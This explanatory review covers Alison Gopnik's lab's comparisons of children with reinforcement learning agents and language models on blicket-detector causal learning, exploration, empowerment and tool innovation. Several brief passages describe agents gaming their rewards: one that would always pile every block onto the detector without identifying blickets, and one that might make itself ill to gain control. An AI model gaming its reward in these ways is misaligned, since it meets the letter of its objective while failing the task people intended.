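# Children and AI systems compared on causal learning and exploration: the studies from Alison Gopnik's lab

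## The lab's question, the blicket detector and the DARPA program

Alison Gopnik is a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how young children learn what causes what. Since about 2020, her group has compared how children and AI systems do on the same tasks. Eliza Kosoy led the first comparison. Eunice Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik wrote *Imitation versus Innovation*, a paper on what children can do that language models cannot yet do. In *Rethinking AI*, Brown describes a talk Gopnik gave on the paper in September 2023.

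Gopnik's lab wants to know which kinds of knowledge a learner can get from text and which it can get only by acting on the world and watching what happens. Language models make this a practical question because they learn mostly from writing. Gopnik calls them cultural technologies, like print and libraries, because they give people access to what others have already found out. The publication list on her website, *Theoretical and Review Papers*, includes a 2025 *Science* article with this idea as its title. If she is right, a model could answer almost any question about kitchen blenders and still do badly with a new machine that nobody has written about, a prediction that experiments could contradict.

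### Children as experimenters

The lab's question comes from a view of childhood that Gopnik has defended for decades, called "theory theory". It holds that children learn about the world much as scientists do, by forming a theory and revising it when they meet evidence that does not fit. These theories are causal models, which represent what makes what happen. A child who has noticed that a lamp glows whenever a fan runs can predict one from the other, but needs a causal model to tell whether switching off the fan would darken the lamp.

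Observation alone often cannot separate those two states of knowledge but intervening can, which is why exploration matters so much to the group. *Exploring Exploration* (Kosoy, Collins and colleagues, 2020) collects the developmental evidence. Babies of 11 months prefer to handle an object that has just seemed to break the rules of solidity or support over a new distractor object. Older children explore more when the evidence does not separate two possible causes. Several studies find that children explore more than adults do and learn more as a result, even when they lose something by exploring. Gopnik's explanation is that childhood is a protected period in which other people supply food and safety, so children can try things that bring no benefit. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that knowing less may also help, since children have fewer settled expectations to interfere, but this is harder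 to test than whether children explore a lot.

### The blicket detector

Gopnik and the psychologist David Sobel introduced the blicket detector, the group's main instrument, in 2000. It is a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are placed on it. "Blicket" is a made-up word and the blocks' appearance doesn't show which ones are blickets, so a child can identify them only from what the machine does. Researchers have used versions of it with children as young as 18 months, according to *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022).

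In an example with three blocks, A and B are blickets and C is not. Under a disjunctive rule, one blicket is enough to light the machine, while under a conjunctive rule it takes at least two blickets on the machine together.

| Blocks on the machine | Disjunctive rule | Conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | lights | dark |
| B | lights | dark |
| C | dark | dark |
| A and B | lights | lights |
| A and C | lights | dark |
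| B and C | lights | dark |
| A, B and C | lights | lights |

So the child has to learn both which blocks are blickets and what kind of causal rule the machine follows. An abstract belief about which kind of rule is likely is called a causal overhypothesis, and it narrows down the specific rules worth testing.

How much a child can learn from a test depends on which overhypothesis is true. Suppose the child does not know which of the three blocks are blickets, puts A on the machine alone, and nothing happens. If one blicket is enough to light the machine, A is not a blicket, and the seven possible sets of blickets shrink to three (B, C, or both). If the machine needs two, the child has learned nothing about which blocks are blickets, because no single block could have lit it, and all four possible sets are still open.

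The overhypothesis also applies to new blocks and new machines, unlike a list of blickets. Kosoy and colleagues give the example of someone trying to turn on the lights in an unfamiliar apartment, who tries the wall switches because they expect switches to control lights. Without that expectation, they would have no more reason to flip a switch than to knock on a wall.

### When children beat adults

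Most machines people meet are disjunctive, or at least adults expect them to be. If children are more open to evidence, they should learn a conjunctive rule more readily than adults. In 2014, Christopher Lucas, Sophie Bridgers, Thomas Griffiths and Gopnik reported in *Cognition* that they do. The numbers here come from an earlier version, *Developmental differences in learning the forms of causal relationships* (Lucas, Gopnik and Griffiths, 2010), which also describes the design.

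The experimenters tested 32 preschoolers, with a mean age of about four and a half, and 143 Berkeley undergraduates, five of whom they excluded for leaving questions blank. Half the children and 88 of the students first saw evidence for a conjunctive machine. Blocks A, B and C each failed to activate it alone, and A and B were the only pair that activated it together. The others saw evidence for a disjunctive machine. Then everyone saw the same events with three new blocks, D, E and F, and said which of them were blickets.

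The experimenters chose those events to be ambiguous. Someone who thinks one blicket is enough would conclude that F is a blicket and that D and E are not. Someone who thinks the machine needs two would conclude that D and F are both blickets and be unsure about E. So anyone who calls D a blicket has probably carried the conjunctive rule over from the first set of blocks.

Children and adults both called D a blicket more often after conjunctive training than after disjunctive training (p < 0.005 in each group), so both groups can learn an overhypothesis from a handful of events. Lucas and colleagues also found that the children were more willing than the adults to adopt the unfamiliar rule. Adults were also reluctant to adopt it in an earlier experiment by Lucas and Griffiths, where they rated D on a scale from 0 (definitely not a blicket) to 10 (definitely one). Their average rating was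 0.23 after disjunctive training and 3.08 after conjunctive training, which is higher but still on the "probably not" side.

The explanation that Lucas and colleagues favour is Bayesian. Write T for an overhypothesis and D for the data (not the block). Bayes' rule says

p(T | D) = p(D | T) p(T) / p(D),

where p(T) is how likely the learner thought T was beforehand, and p(D | T) averages over all the specific causal structures that T allows. Some invented numbers show the effect. Say the training events are ten times as probable under a conjunctive rule as under a disjunctive one. A learner who began with even odds ends up about 91% confident that the machine is conjunctive. A learner who began at twenty to one against, after years of light switches and doorbells, sees exactly the same events and ends up at 33%. The second learner has made no error. Long experience makes ordinary machines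 easier to learn and odd ones harder.

A general tendency to say "yes, that's a blicket" would not explain the children's result, because it would also have led to more "yes" answers after disjunctive training. The comparison between age groups is less well controlled. Each child sat with an experimenter and went through the whole procedure twice with different objects, while the students watched in groups during a lecture and wrote down their answers. The sample was also small, with sixteen children per condition. Still, the 2014 paper reported the same advantage for children, and Kosoy and colleagues treat it as established.

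In all this work, the experimenter chose the evidence and the child watched. Kosoy's group later built a virtual detector so that children could choose their own tests and a program could use it too.

### Two kinds of machine learner

Most of the programs in these comparisons are of two types. One is the reinforcement learning (RL) agent, which learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022), for instance, an agent could try blocks on a simulated detector for as long as it chose before taking a quiz, where the reward was +1 for identifying a blicket and −1 for a wrong label. RL agents usually start with no knowledge of how their world works and need a great deal of practice. Kosoy and colleagues (2020) point out that psychologists measure children's learning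 over a handful of trials, while computer scientists measure the learning of curious RL agents over millions of steps.

Developers train a large language model (LLM) on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and often train it further, for example to follow instructions. Its training text may include thousands of descriptions of switches and circuits, and perhaps of blicket experiments, but unlike a child, it may never have pressed a switch. Researchers can describe a detector to it in words and ask which blocks are blickets, or let it choose a test and tell it the result. If developers have also trained the model by trial and error, its success on a causal task no longer shows what it can learn from text alone, which complicates Gopnik's question.

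### Machine Common Sense

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, partly funded the early comparisons. The agency's page on its *Machine Common Sense* program describes common sense as the unspoken background knowledge that nearly all people share, such as how objects behave and why people act as they do. DARPA considered the lack of common sense the most significant barrier between narrow AI and more general, human-like systems.

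DARPA's program backed two strategies. One was to build a system that learns about objects, agents and places from experience, as a child does. The other was to build a system that learns by reading the web, "like a research librarian", and answers questions about everyday matters. This is close to Gopnik's division between acting and reading. But the call for proposals, DARPA's *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), assigned infant experiments to the first kind of system and question-and-answer benchmarks to the second. Because the two would take different tests, even a full set of scores could not have shown which kinds of knowledge require which kind of learning.

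DARPA planned four years of work, starting in June 2019. Several teams would build the childlike models, and a separate team would test them every six months against milestones that babies reach between birth and 18 months. At the first level of testing, a model had to detect surprising events; at the second, learn the properties of a newly introduced object, agent or place; and at the third, solve problems. The first-year target was to match human performance on 30% of the first-level milestones. The fourth-year targets were 80% at the first level, 80% for objects and 50% for agents and places at the second, and 50% at the third. DARPA described these figures as the expected pace of progress and did not intend to drop teams that missed them.

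The first level borrows a method from infant research, violation of expectation. Babies look longer at events that seem impossible, so looking time reveals what they expected. A program has no gaze, so it has to output a signal of surprise. Moore, Oakes and colleagues, who belonged to the evaluation team, describe one test in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (2022). An object crosses a room and passes behind two screens, and in the impossible version it never appears in the gap between them. The team varied the object's path, whether there were screens, and whether the object had appeared in training, so that they could trace a failure to a cause. They also gave the builders a scene generator that could make only possible scenes, which kept them from training their programs on the impossible ones.

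On possible scenes, the programs did better on average when nothing hid the object. They also did better with objects that moved in a straight line than with objects tossed in an arc. Every program misclassified possible scenes as impossible more often than the reverse. Moore and colleagues don't give scores by team because their subject is the tests, not the results.

Another evaluation team tested babies and machines on the same material. The team had built the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, six tasks about other agents' goals and actions, and collected 288 responses from 11-month-olds. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023) reports that the babies expected agents to be rational and to pursue goals, and that three neural-network models of the time failed to capture what the babies knew.

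DARPA's own announcement was mostly about robots. DARPA (2022) credited Oregon State University with a two-legged robot that could walk while carrying sloshing liquids, and a University of Utah group with a robot hand that grasped unfamiliar objects more than 93% of the time, compared with 78% for existing methods. The announcement has no figures for the infant milestones.

### Berkeley's project

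Berkeley's project, "MESS: Model-Building, Exploratory, Social System", was funded by grant N66001-19-2-4034. AFCEA, a trade association for military communications, reported in *UC Berkeley Looks into AI Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning* that the agreement was worth $9,477,951 and ran from September 9, 2019 to September 8, 2023. It was one of nine awards from 42 proposals. The project's stated purpose was to study learning mechanisms in order to create computational models, which puts it on the "learn like a child" side of the program.

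The papers' co-author lists give a fair idea of who took part, though not every co-author was necessarily a member of the project. Gopnik and Kosoy worked with Berkeley computer scientists, including John Canny, David Chan and Jasmine Collins, and with researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The 2020 paper comparing children and RL agents in virtual mazes acknowledges funding from the program, and Kosoy and colleagues name MESS in their 2022 paper on machines and causal overhypotheses.

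The Berkeley result that DARPA publicised came from robotics and involved no children. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a four-legged robot entirely in simulation and sent it over rocks, sand, stairs and long grass with no further tuning. One part of the software controls the legs, and a second part adjusts that control as conditions change. The robot kept its footing by sensing its own body, without cameras. A follow-up, *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022), applied the method to two-legged robots, also with the DARPA program's support.

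The studies of children were not part of DARPA's official evaluation. Separate teams handled that evaluation, and it only covered abilities up to those of an 18-month-old, while the children Kosoy tested with the blicket detector were four and five. But DARPA's call invited the model-building teams to propose companion experiments in developmental psychology, and the comparisons of children with agents fit that description well.

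## How children and artificial agents explore the same virtual worlds

In the earliest of these comparisons, Kosoy and colleagues (2020) had four- and five-year-olds explore mazes in DeepMind Lab, a 3D game world made for training reinforcement learning agents. The children used a controller that offered the same four moves an agent has. They first explored a maze with no goal, then searched a maze with the same layout for a "gummy". Those who had explored least, covering about 22% of the first maze, took 95 steps on average to find it. A middle group had covered 44% and took 89 steps, while those who had explored most had covered up to 71% and took 66 steps.

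This fits the idea that free exploration gives children a mental map they can use later, but children who are better with the controller would also cover more ground and reach the goal sooner. And when the experimenters blocked the direct route, how much a child had explored no longer predicted how fast they got there. In a companion experiment, some children followed a trail of apples to the goal, which gave them little reason to look around. They explored less than the others but, contrary to the researchers' prediction, did no worse once the experimenters removed the apples and blocked the route.

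These results were all preliminary, as the team was still collecting data. The paper reported no results for RL agents in the maze. Kosoy and colleagues predicted that agents would search less systematically than children, because most methods reward an agent for returning to interesting places it has already found by chance, but they had not yet tested this.

### Free play with a virtual blicket detector

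In a 2022 experiment, Kosoy and colleagues tried their virtual blicket detector on 85 children aged four and five at a science museum. A child could put any of three blocks on the machine and press a check mark to see whether it lit up. Two of the three blocks were always blickets. The machine followed the disjunctive rule for about half the children and the conjunctive rule for the rest.

The experimenters also varied what the children saw beforehand. All the children watched a video of two other machines, one with polka dots and one with stripes. In the "given hypothesis" condition, the video showed that a machine could follow either rule. In the "not given" condition, the evidence fitted many rules. Then the experimenter brought out a third machine with new blocks, said it could work like either of the others, and asked the child to figure out how it worked and make it go. Once it lit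 up, the experimenter kept asking whether the child wanted to try anything else, until the child said no or ten minutes had passed.

| Demonstration and rule | Children | Tests | Different combinations | Seconds to first light | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given, disjunctive | 23 | 15.4 | 5.4 | 12 | 192 |
| Given, conjunctive | 22 | 12.7 | 5.4 | 24 | 165 |
| Not given, disjunctive | 20 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 12 | 182 |
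| Not given, conjunctive | 20 | 12.2 | 3.9 | 22 | 209 |

These figures are averages per child, except for the number of children. In every condition, the children lit the machine in under half a minute and then kept testing for another two or three minutes. So they wanted more than to see it light up, although the experimenter's repeated question must have encouraged some of the extra testing.

Kosoy and colleagues checked whether each child's tests gave enough evidence for a perfect reasoner to work out how the blicket detector worked. In the given condition, 71% of children produced enough evidence, compared with 32% in the not given condition (p = 0.002). Nearly half of the 85 children therefore stopped before they had enough evidence. In all conditions, children were still more likely to call a block a blicket if it was one, but they made many mistakes.

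### What an ideal learner would test

Kosoy and colleagues compared the children with ideal learners, mathematical models that choose the most informative tests for a fixed list of hypotheses. They did not train RL agents for this paper, but the group did in separate work, which the next section covers.

The list has 11 possible structures, one for each set of blickets that a rule allows: seven disjunctive and four conjunctive. If all 11 are equally likely, the learner starts with log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits of uncertainty. A test has only two outcomes, so it can remove at most one bit on average, and it does best when the two outcomes are about equally likely. If p is the chance that the machine lights up, the expected information gain is

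−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Putting A on alone lights the machine in 4 of the 11 cases, the disjunctive ones in which A is a blicket, so the gain is about 0.95 bits (p = 4/11). Putting A and B on together lights it in 8 of the 11 cases, the six disjunctive ones in which A or B is a blicket and the two conjunctive ones in which both are, so the gain is about 0.85 bits. With all three blocks on, the machine always lights up and the learner gains no information.

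The ideal learner starts by testing a single block, A. If A lights the machine, the rule must be disjunctive, and testing B and C separately identifies the structure. If A doesn't light it, seven structures remain, and the best next test is A and B together, which would light the machine in four of them. This strategy takes 3.55 tests on average, the lowest average possible for yes-or-no tests when 11 structures are equally likely.

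Putting all three blocks on the machine is the surest way to light it, but it gives no information about which ones are blickets. Kosoy and colleagues point out that an RL agent rewarded only for lighting the machine would learn to do this every time and would never identify them.

### More hypotheses, or a patchy search?

The children ran roughly 9 to 15 tests, while the ideal learner needs three or four, and many still missed the answer. Kosoy and colleagues think this is because the children were considering more than 11 possibilities. About two thirds of them tried the same blocks in a different order, and many repeated a test. Neither helps a learner who knows that order doesn't matter and that the machine is reliable, but nobody had told the children that. One child used all three blocks every time and varied only the order, apparently to check whether order or chance affected the result.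 Another tested single blocks and then pairs, much as a scientist might.

The experiment doesn't establish that a longer list of hypotheses held back the children in the not given condition, though this is probably true of some of them. If the longer list were the explanation, they should have tested order more often than children in the given condition, who had better grounds for ignoring it. But 65% of them tried different orders, against 67% in the given condition, which surprised the researchers. Children who take all the blocks off and put them back will also often change the order without intending to test it.

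A rough calculation also suggests that the demonstrations may have helped mainly by getting children to try more combinations, rather than by improving their choices. If a child picked at random from the seven available combinations, without repeats, four would be enough to settle the answer about 37% of the time and five about 67% of the time, averaged over the two rules. Children in the not given condition tried about 3.8 combinations and settled it 32% of the time, while those in the given condition tried 5.4 and settled it 71% of the time.

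Comparing children with an ideal learner that never makes a careless choice can't show which of the two explanations is right. Researchers could model one learner that considers order and chance and another that sometimes picks at random, then see which better predicts each child's next test. They could also build a machine for which order does matter. Children who consider order should work out how that machine operates, while a learner limited to the 11 structures never could.

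### Crafter

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, moved the comparison from the blicket detector, which has three blocks and one light, to Crafter, a simplified video game similar to Minecraft. Players gather wood and stone, make tools, find food and fight off monsters. When they die, they start again in a new world. The game records achievements, such as making a pickaxe, and some of these depend on earlier ones.

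The team recruited 51 children but found the game too hard for the youngest, so they analysed only the 26 who were at least eight years old, along with 24 adults. Participants watched a short video about the controls and played for up to 20 minutes with no score and no stated aim. The researchers also trained three kinds of reinforcement learning agent for a million steps each. Two had an intrinsic reward, which is a reward for exploration itself. NovelD earned it for crossing from familiar into new territory, and APT for reaching a wide variety of states. The third, called Reward, earned points for achievements and for staying healthy. A fourth agent acted at random.

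Lidayan and colleagues then measured everyone's play in three ways:

- **Entropy** is the variety of states a player visits, −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the share of time spent in state s. It is low for a player who stays in one spot and high for one who divides their time evenly among many situations.
- **Information gain** here means novelty. Trying an action in a given situation N times counts as log(1 + N) in total, so in base 2 the first try adds 1 bit, the second 0.58 and the tenth only 0.14. (The ideal learner's information gain was a different quantity, the reduction in uncertainty over a list of hypotheses.)
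- **Empowerment** is how much control a player's actions give over what happens next. For a state s it is the largest possible mutual information between the action and the next state, max I(A; S′ | s), and the researchers added this up over all states.

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) illustrate empowerment in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* with a light switch and a dimmer dial. A switch with two positions gives one bit of control, while a dial with, say, eight distinct levels gives three. If turning the dial picked one of the eight levels at random, it would give no control, however varied the results.

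Adults did best, scoring higher than the children on every exploration measure except breadth and higher than both intrinsically motivated agents on every measure. The Reward agent equalled the adults on the average number of achievements per game, which its reward closely matched. Both NovelD and Reward had higher empowerment than the children.

The clearest difference was that the agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions as the humans to reach similar performance. By the paper's figures, a person took about 100 seconds to complete 500 steps, so a full 20-minute session comes to about 6,000 steps. But 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft before, while the agents began with no knowledge of what trees or pickaxes were for. The gap therefore reflects the humans' years of prior knowledge as well as their skill at exploring.

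Players with higher entropy and empowerment also unlocked more achievements, but the study found no such link for information gain. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas empowerment kept rising, so Lidayan and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for variety early on and for control later. However, the correlations are partly built into the measures, because the researchers counted the player's inventory as part of the state. A player who makes a new tool therefore unlocks an achievement and enters a new state at the same time. None of the agents were rewarded for empowerment, so the study couldn't show whether such a reward would help.

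The team also transcribed what players said to themselves. Children who voiced goals more often ("I need meat!") unlocked more achievements per game. The correlation was strong (0.8, p = 0.005), but it was based on only ten children, and the researchers ran several such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. They call the finding preliminary.

Variety may matter less for causal learning than it seemed to in Crafter. Dai and Gopnik, in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2025), asked adults to discover a hidden rule, then tested what they had learned. In a game of combining ingredients, only empowerment predicted who answered correctly, and the evidence was weak because the three measures together barely improved the prediction (p = 0.084). In a blicket task with an unreliable detector, empowerment and information gain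 both clearly predicted success. Entropy, the measure of variety, did not predict success in either task.

### Star machines

Gopnik thinks empowerment could connect two approaches that have developed separately. Bayesian accounts of causal learning describe how a learner should revise a causal model, but not what drives the learner to experiment. Reinforcement learning describes what drives an agent to act, but usually does not explain how it could build a causal model. Gopnik argued in *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain* (2024) that gaining empowerment and learning about causes go together, and Yiu and colleagues develop the idea. On their view, X causes Y if changing X would change Y, so anyone looking for actions that reliably make a difference is already looking for causes.

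One set of studies tested whether people notice control and variety, the two ingredients of empowerment. In the first study, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines turn one star into another. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot. One machine always made the same size of star, whichever slot the star went into, another made a size that matched the slot, and the third made sizes at random.

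Participants then had to make new things. When asked for an extra-small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the new extra-small slot on the matching machine, compared with 33% expected by chance. When they had to apply the pattern to hats, children chose a suitable slot for a given size 56% of the time and adults 87%. When asked for a dim light bulb, which required applying the pattern to brightness instead of size, 48% of children and 69% of adults succeeded, compared with 17% expected by chance.

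In the second study, 66 children and 60 adults tried out two machines for themselves. One controlled the star's size but set its brightness at random, and the other did the reverse. 46% of children and 63% of adults chose the right one of eight slots to make an extra-large star. When asked which machine they would keep for making things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that controlled size. So even children could ignore a feature that varied a lot but they couldn't control.

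These results show that children recognise control and can use it when someone gives them a goal. The best evidence on whether they seek control for its own sake comes from a question at the end of the first study. Participants chose one machine to keep for "work", which meant making new things, and one to keep for play. For work, 49% of the children chose the machine with both control and variety. For play, only 31% did, and the children's choices were spread about evenly across the three machines. Among adults, 59% chose the machine with both for play. If empowerment were the main driver of children's exploration, their preference for that machine should have been clearest in play.

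For AI, Yiu and colleagues propose that empowerment could guide agents towards causal knowledge. An agent rewarded for novelty can get stuck watching television static, which is always new. An agent rewarded for empowerment gains nothing from static, because its actions don't affect it. Yiu and colleagues didn't test the proposal on a machine, but others have since trained agents this way. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), Ji, Lin and colleagues trained agents that unlocked 7 or 8 of the 22 achievements in the game Crafter, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that relied on intrinsic rewards. The agents learned to make tools, fight off zombies and build shelters without any reward for doing so. But training took a billion steps, and the researchers had to choose what the agents were rewarded for controlling. They limited it to the inventory, because an agent rewarded for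 control over its own health might learn to make itself ill.

An agent can also become more empowered without learning anything new about causes. One of Ji and colleagues' agents, a simulated ant, walked to the middle of its arena, where it could move in the most directions. Yiu and colleagues recognise that RL usually treats empowerment as depending on where the agent is, but they argue that building a better causal model is a far more effective way to gain it. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, turned this idea into a measure of how much a change to an agent's model expands what it can then model and plan. Simulated agents that used the measure to decide how finely to observe a system scored 0.70 out of 1 for recovering its causal links, compared with 0.43 when they used information gain instead.

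Seeking control can also make an agent explore too little. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, found that agents seeking empowerment sometimes stayed in a "comfort zone" where everything was predictable, while agents seeking novelty could end up going back and forth between the same few states. In the simpler of their two kinds of agent, combining empowerment with information gain balanced exploration and safety better. The children's choices in the star-machine study are also consistent with a mixture of motives, since they favoured control when they had something to make but were as happy with the random machine when they could just play.

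## How machines scored on tasks designed for children

Free exploration has no right answer, so the comparisons so far mostly describe how children and agents behave. In 2022 and 2023, Gopnik's lab also gave machines versions of children's tasks that researchers could score. Those machines were far weaker than the models of 2026, so their scores are evidence about AI at the time.

### Agents on the blicket detector

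In 2022, Kosoy and colleagues adapted the virtual blicket detector for machines and made it easier than the children's version. An agent received a symbol for each block instead of a picture, could place several blocks on the detector at once, and got the result after every action. It then answered the quiz on which blocks were blickets.

The team trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and PPO2, for up to 3 million steps, or as many as 120,000 rounds with the detector. Agents trained on every causal structure learned the task. Those with memory did better because they could combine the results of earlier tests.

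To test whether the agents could generalize, the researchers left some structures out of training. For example, some agents trained only on conjunctive machines and were then tested on both kinds, while others trained on four of the six structures and were tested on the remaining two. None did well on structures that were not in their training. But agents could tell after very few steps whether a machine was conjunctive or disjunctive, even when they couldn't work out which blocks were blickets.

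Kosoy and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly memorised patterns, but added that with only a handful of possible hypotheses, the agents may have had too little data to generalise from. This caveat is serious because an agent trained on four structures can earn the maximum reward by memorising four answers, and nothing in its training rewards it for finding a general rule. Tabular Q-learning, which stores a value for each action after each history of tests, reached the maximum reward in 292 steps on average, although it can't generalise at all. Machines with many more blocks would give an agent many more structures to learn from, so failure on a new one would be stronger evidence that the agent can't generalise.

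The team also tried imitation learners, which learn from recordings of other players. One of these, a decision transformer, learns which actions tend to lead to more reward. It averaged only 0.16 points out of 3 when it learned from a player that acted at random. This player had an even chance of going to the quiz at every step, so 97% of its games reached the quiz within five steps. When the researchers made the random player explore for at least five steps before the quiz, the transformer's average rose to 2.06, and with a minimum of 15 steps it reached 2.37. Recordings of the trained RL agents led to averages of only 0.14 to 0.74, apparently because those agents also stopped exploring too early.

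This gives some support to Gopnik's emphasis on exploration, since the same learner did far better with more evidence. But the extra exploration was random, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing tests as children do would have helped. Forced exploration made the standard RL agents worse.

### GPT-3 and PaLM

Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, didn't have to explore. Kosoy and colleagues described the detector in words and told the models the outcome of at least six of the seven possible combinations of the new blocks. They then asked which blocks were blickets and whether the new machine worked like the striped or the dotted machine in the demonstrations. PaLM also did a version with two worked examples.

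| Demonstration and rule | GPT-3 | PaLM | PaLM with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given, disjunctive | right rule, 6 wrong blocks | wrong rule, 1 wrong block | all correct |
| Given, conjunctive | right rule, 1 wrong block | all correct | all correct |
| Not given, disjunctive | 7 wrong blocks | named no blocks | 1 wrong block |
| Not given, conjunctive | 7 wrong blocks | blocks correct | missed 1 block, 1 wrong block |

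In the "not given" condition, there was no way to tell which earlier machine the new one resembled, so the researchers scored only the blocks. In the "given" condition, the models named the right rule in five cases out of six. This is not strong evidence, because random guessing would get at least five right about 11% of the time. The worked examples also explained both rules, so PaLM only had to choose between them. Each entry in the table is based on a single answer.

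The scoring was also harsh on GPT-3. The prompt asked which objects were blickets without limiting the question to the new machine. In the first case, GPT-3 named seven objects, and the researchers counted six as wrong. Three of those six were blickets on the earlier machines, and the other three were clear mistakes.

PaLM's answers after the worked examples fit Gopnik's view of language models better. In the "not given" condition, each example ended by calling one block a blicket and another "maybe a blicket". PaLM copied that form both times, although the test results for the new machine left nothing uncertain.

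### LaMDA and the twelve experiments

Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, tested a wider range of abilities. They turned twelve classic experiments from developmental psychology into text and ran each one ten times on LaMDA, a Google language model. They preferred LaMDA partly because its developers had not used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Such training might remove a model's most revealing mistakes.

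Two of the researchers and two coders unfamiliar with the project rated the answers from 0 to 5. A 5 meant completely correct answers and "equal proficiency to a child", a 3 meant that 50% to 74% of the answers were correct, and a 0 meant an irrelevant or invented answer, or a failed control question.

| Domain | Average score | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and moral understanding | 4.33 | Preferring someone who helps to someone who hinders: 5.0 | Offering help when an obstacle is in the way: 3.62 |
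| Perception | 2.91 | Recognising an irrational way to reach a goal: 4.2 | Keeping count of birds behind a curtain: 1.64 |
| Theory of mind | 2.86 | Saying where someone will think a moved toy is: 3.74 | A variation involving trusted communication: 2.1 |
| Causal reasoning | 1.34 | One gear pushing another: 3.42 | Blicket detector, not given, disjunctive: 0.44 |

Researchers ask control questions to check that a child has followed the task. In the best-known theory of mind test, Anne moves Sally's toy while Sally is away. The test question is where Sally thinks the toy is, and the control question is where it really is. A child who can't say where the toy really is has lost track of the story, so a correct answer to the test question wouldn't show that the child understands what Sally believes.

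In pilot tests, LaMDA cited the published papers, a problem the researchers never have with children. Gopnik and Sobel had chosen the word "blicket" because no child would know it, but after two decades of research it was common in the scientific literature, and so in LaMDA's training data. Kosoy and colleagues replaced it with "zerpda", renamed Sally and Anne as Rose and Eliza, and changed objects and colours. A model could still recognise the structure of a famous experiment under new names. Such leakage makes the high scores more doubtful than the low ones, since having seen the answers should usually help.

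Kosoy and colleagues suggest that social and moral understanding may be available through language, while causal learning may require exploring the world. The study's design can't support that conclusion. They tested no new children and instead compared LaMDA's answers with published results from experiments that used puppets, gears and real machines. Several of those experiments measured how long babies looked at something. In the object permanence test, for example, LaMDA had to say whether a car still existed after driving behind a curtain. A model can learn from text to say yes, but a five-month-old can't answer the question at all, so LaMDA's answer isn't equivalent to a baby's looking time.

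The paper also describes the averages for perception and theory of mind as "at chance". Chance is the score someone would get by guessing on a multiple-choice test, but this scale has no such score, because LaMDA wrote its own answers and the raters gave zeros for several different failures. The paper applies the label inconsistently, counting a 3.74 for the Sally and Anne story as at chance but a 3.62 on one of the helping tasks as above chance.

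Another weakness of the causal score is that it averages eight conditions with very different results. The six that used a blicket machine average 0.88, while the two with gears average 2.72, not far below the scores for perception and theory of mind. LaMDA therefore did exceptionally badly only on the blicket machine. Its answers there included strange internet links and the claim that the zerpda was a bright blue wig, which a model might also produce if it had lost track of the conversation.

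The gear task is more informative. LaMDA scored 3.42 on the common arrangement, in which one gear pushed another, and 2.02 on the unusual one, in which two gears had to push each other. Children in the original study accepted both kinds of arrangement equally readily. LaMDA's lower score on the unusual arrangement would be expected from a model that relies on the causal relations people usually write about, although that arrangement was also more complicated.

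### The teapot and the compass

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik's *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023) made the comparison using everyday objects. Participants had to solve a problem without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. They could choose a ruler, which people associate with a compass but which doesn't help; a round-bottomed teapot, which they could trace around; or a stove, which is irrelevant. In a separate question, participants chose the object that went best with a compass, and the right answer was the ruler.

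The researchers tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. They asked each model every question six times, with the options in every possible order, because the order sometimes changed the answer.

| | Choosing the associated object | Choosing the novel tool |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
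| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Every model did worse at finding a new tool than at matching familiar objects, while adults did better at finding the new tool. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 found it only 8.9% of the time, well below the 33% expected from picking at random. The association between rulers and compasses probably drew the model away from the teapot.

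The gap between GPT-4 and the children is less certain. GPT-4 scored 9.3 points lower on novel tools, with standard errors of 4.3 points for GPT-4 and 3.2 for the children. By a rough calculation, the gap is about 1.7 times its own standard error, short of the usual threshold of two. The gap between GPT-4 and the adults, at almost 20 points, is much clearer.

The children also watched animations, while the models had only text. Yiu and colleagues mention ongoing work in which children did well with text descriptions alone, which would make this difference less important.

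### Imitation, innovation and cultural technologies

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik used these results to argue that a language model is a cultural technology, more like a library than a person, and that people ask the wrong question when they debate how intelligent it is.

The argument starts from the difference between passing on what others say or do, whether or not it is true, and learning by checking beliefs against the world and revising them. Children learn in both ways. They sometimes copy every step of an action they have watched, even steps that obviously do nothing, but they also run their own experiments. A model trained to predict text learns to pass on what people have written, and this training doesn't reward it for checking whether the text is true.

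Yiu and colleagues connect this to a second contrast, between imitation and innovation. Imitation, in their sense, includes small generalisations within what is already known. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Innovation goes beyond what is known, often by using a causal model. To choose the teapot, a person has to understand that tracing an object leaves a line in its shape.

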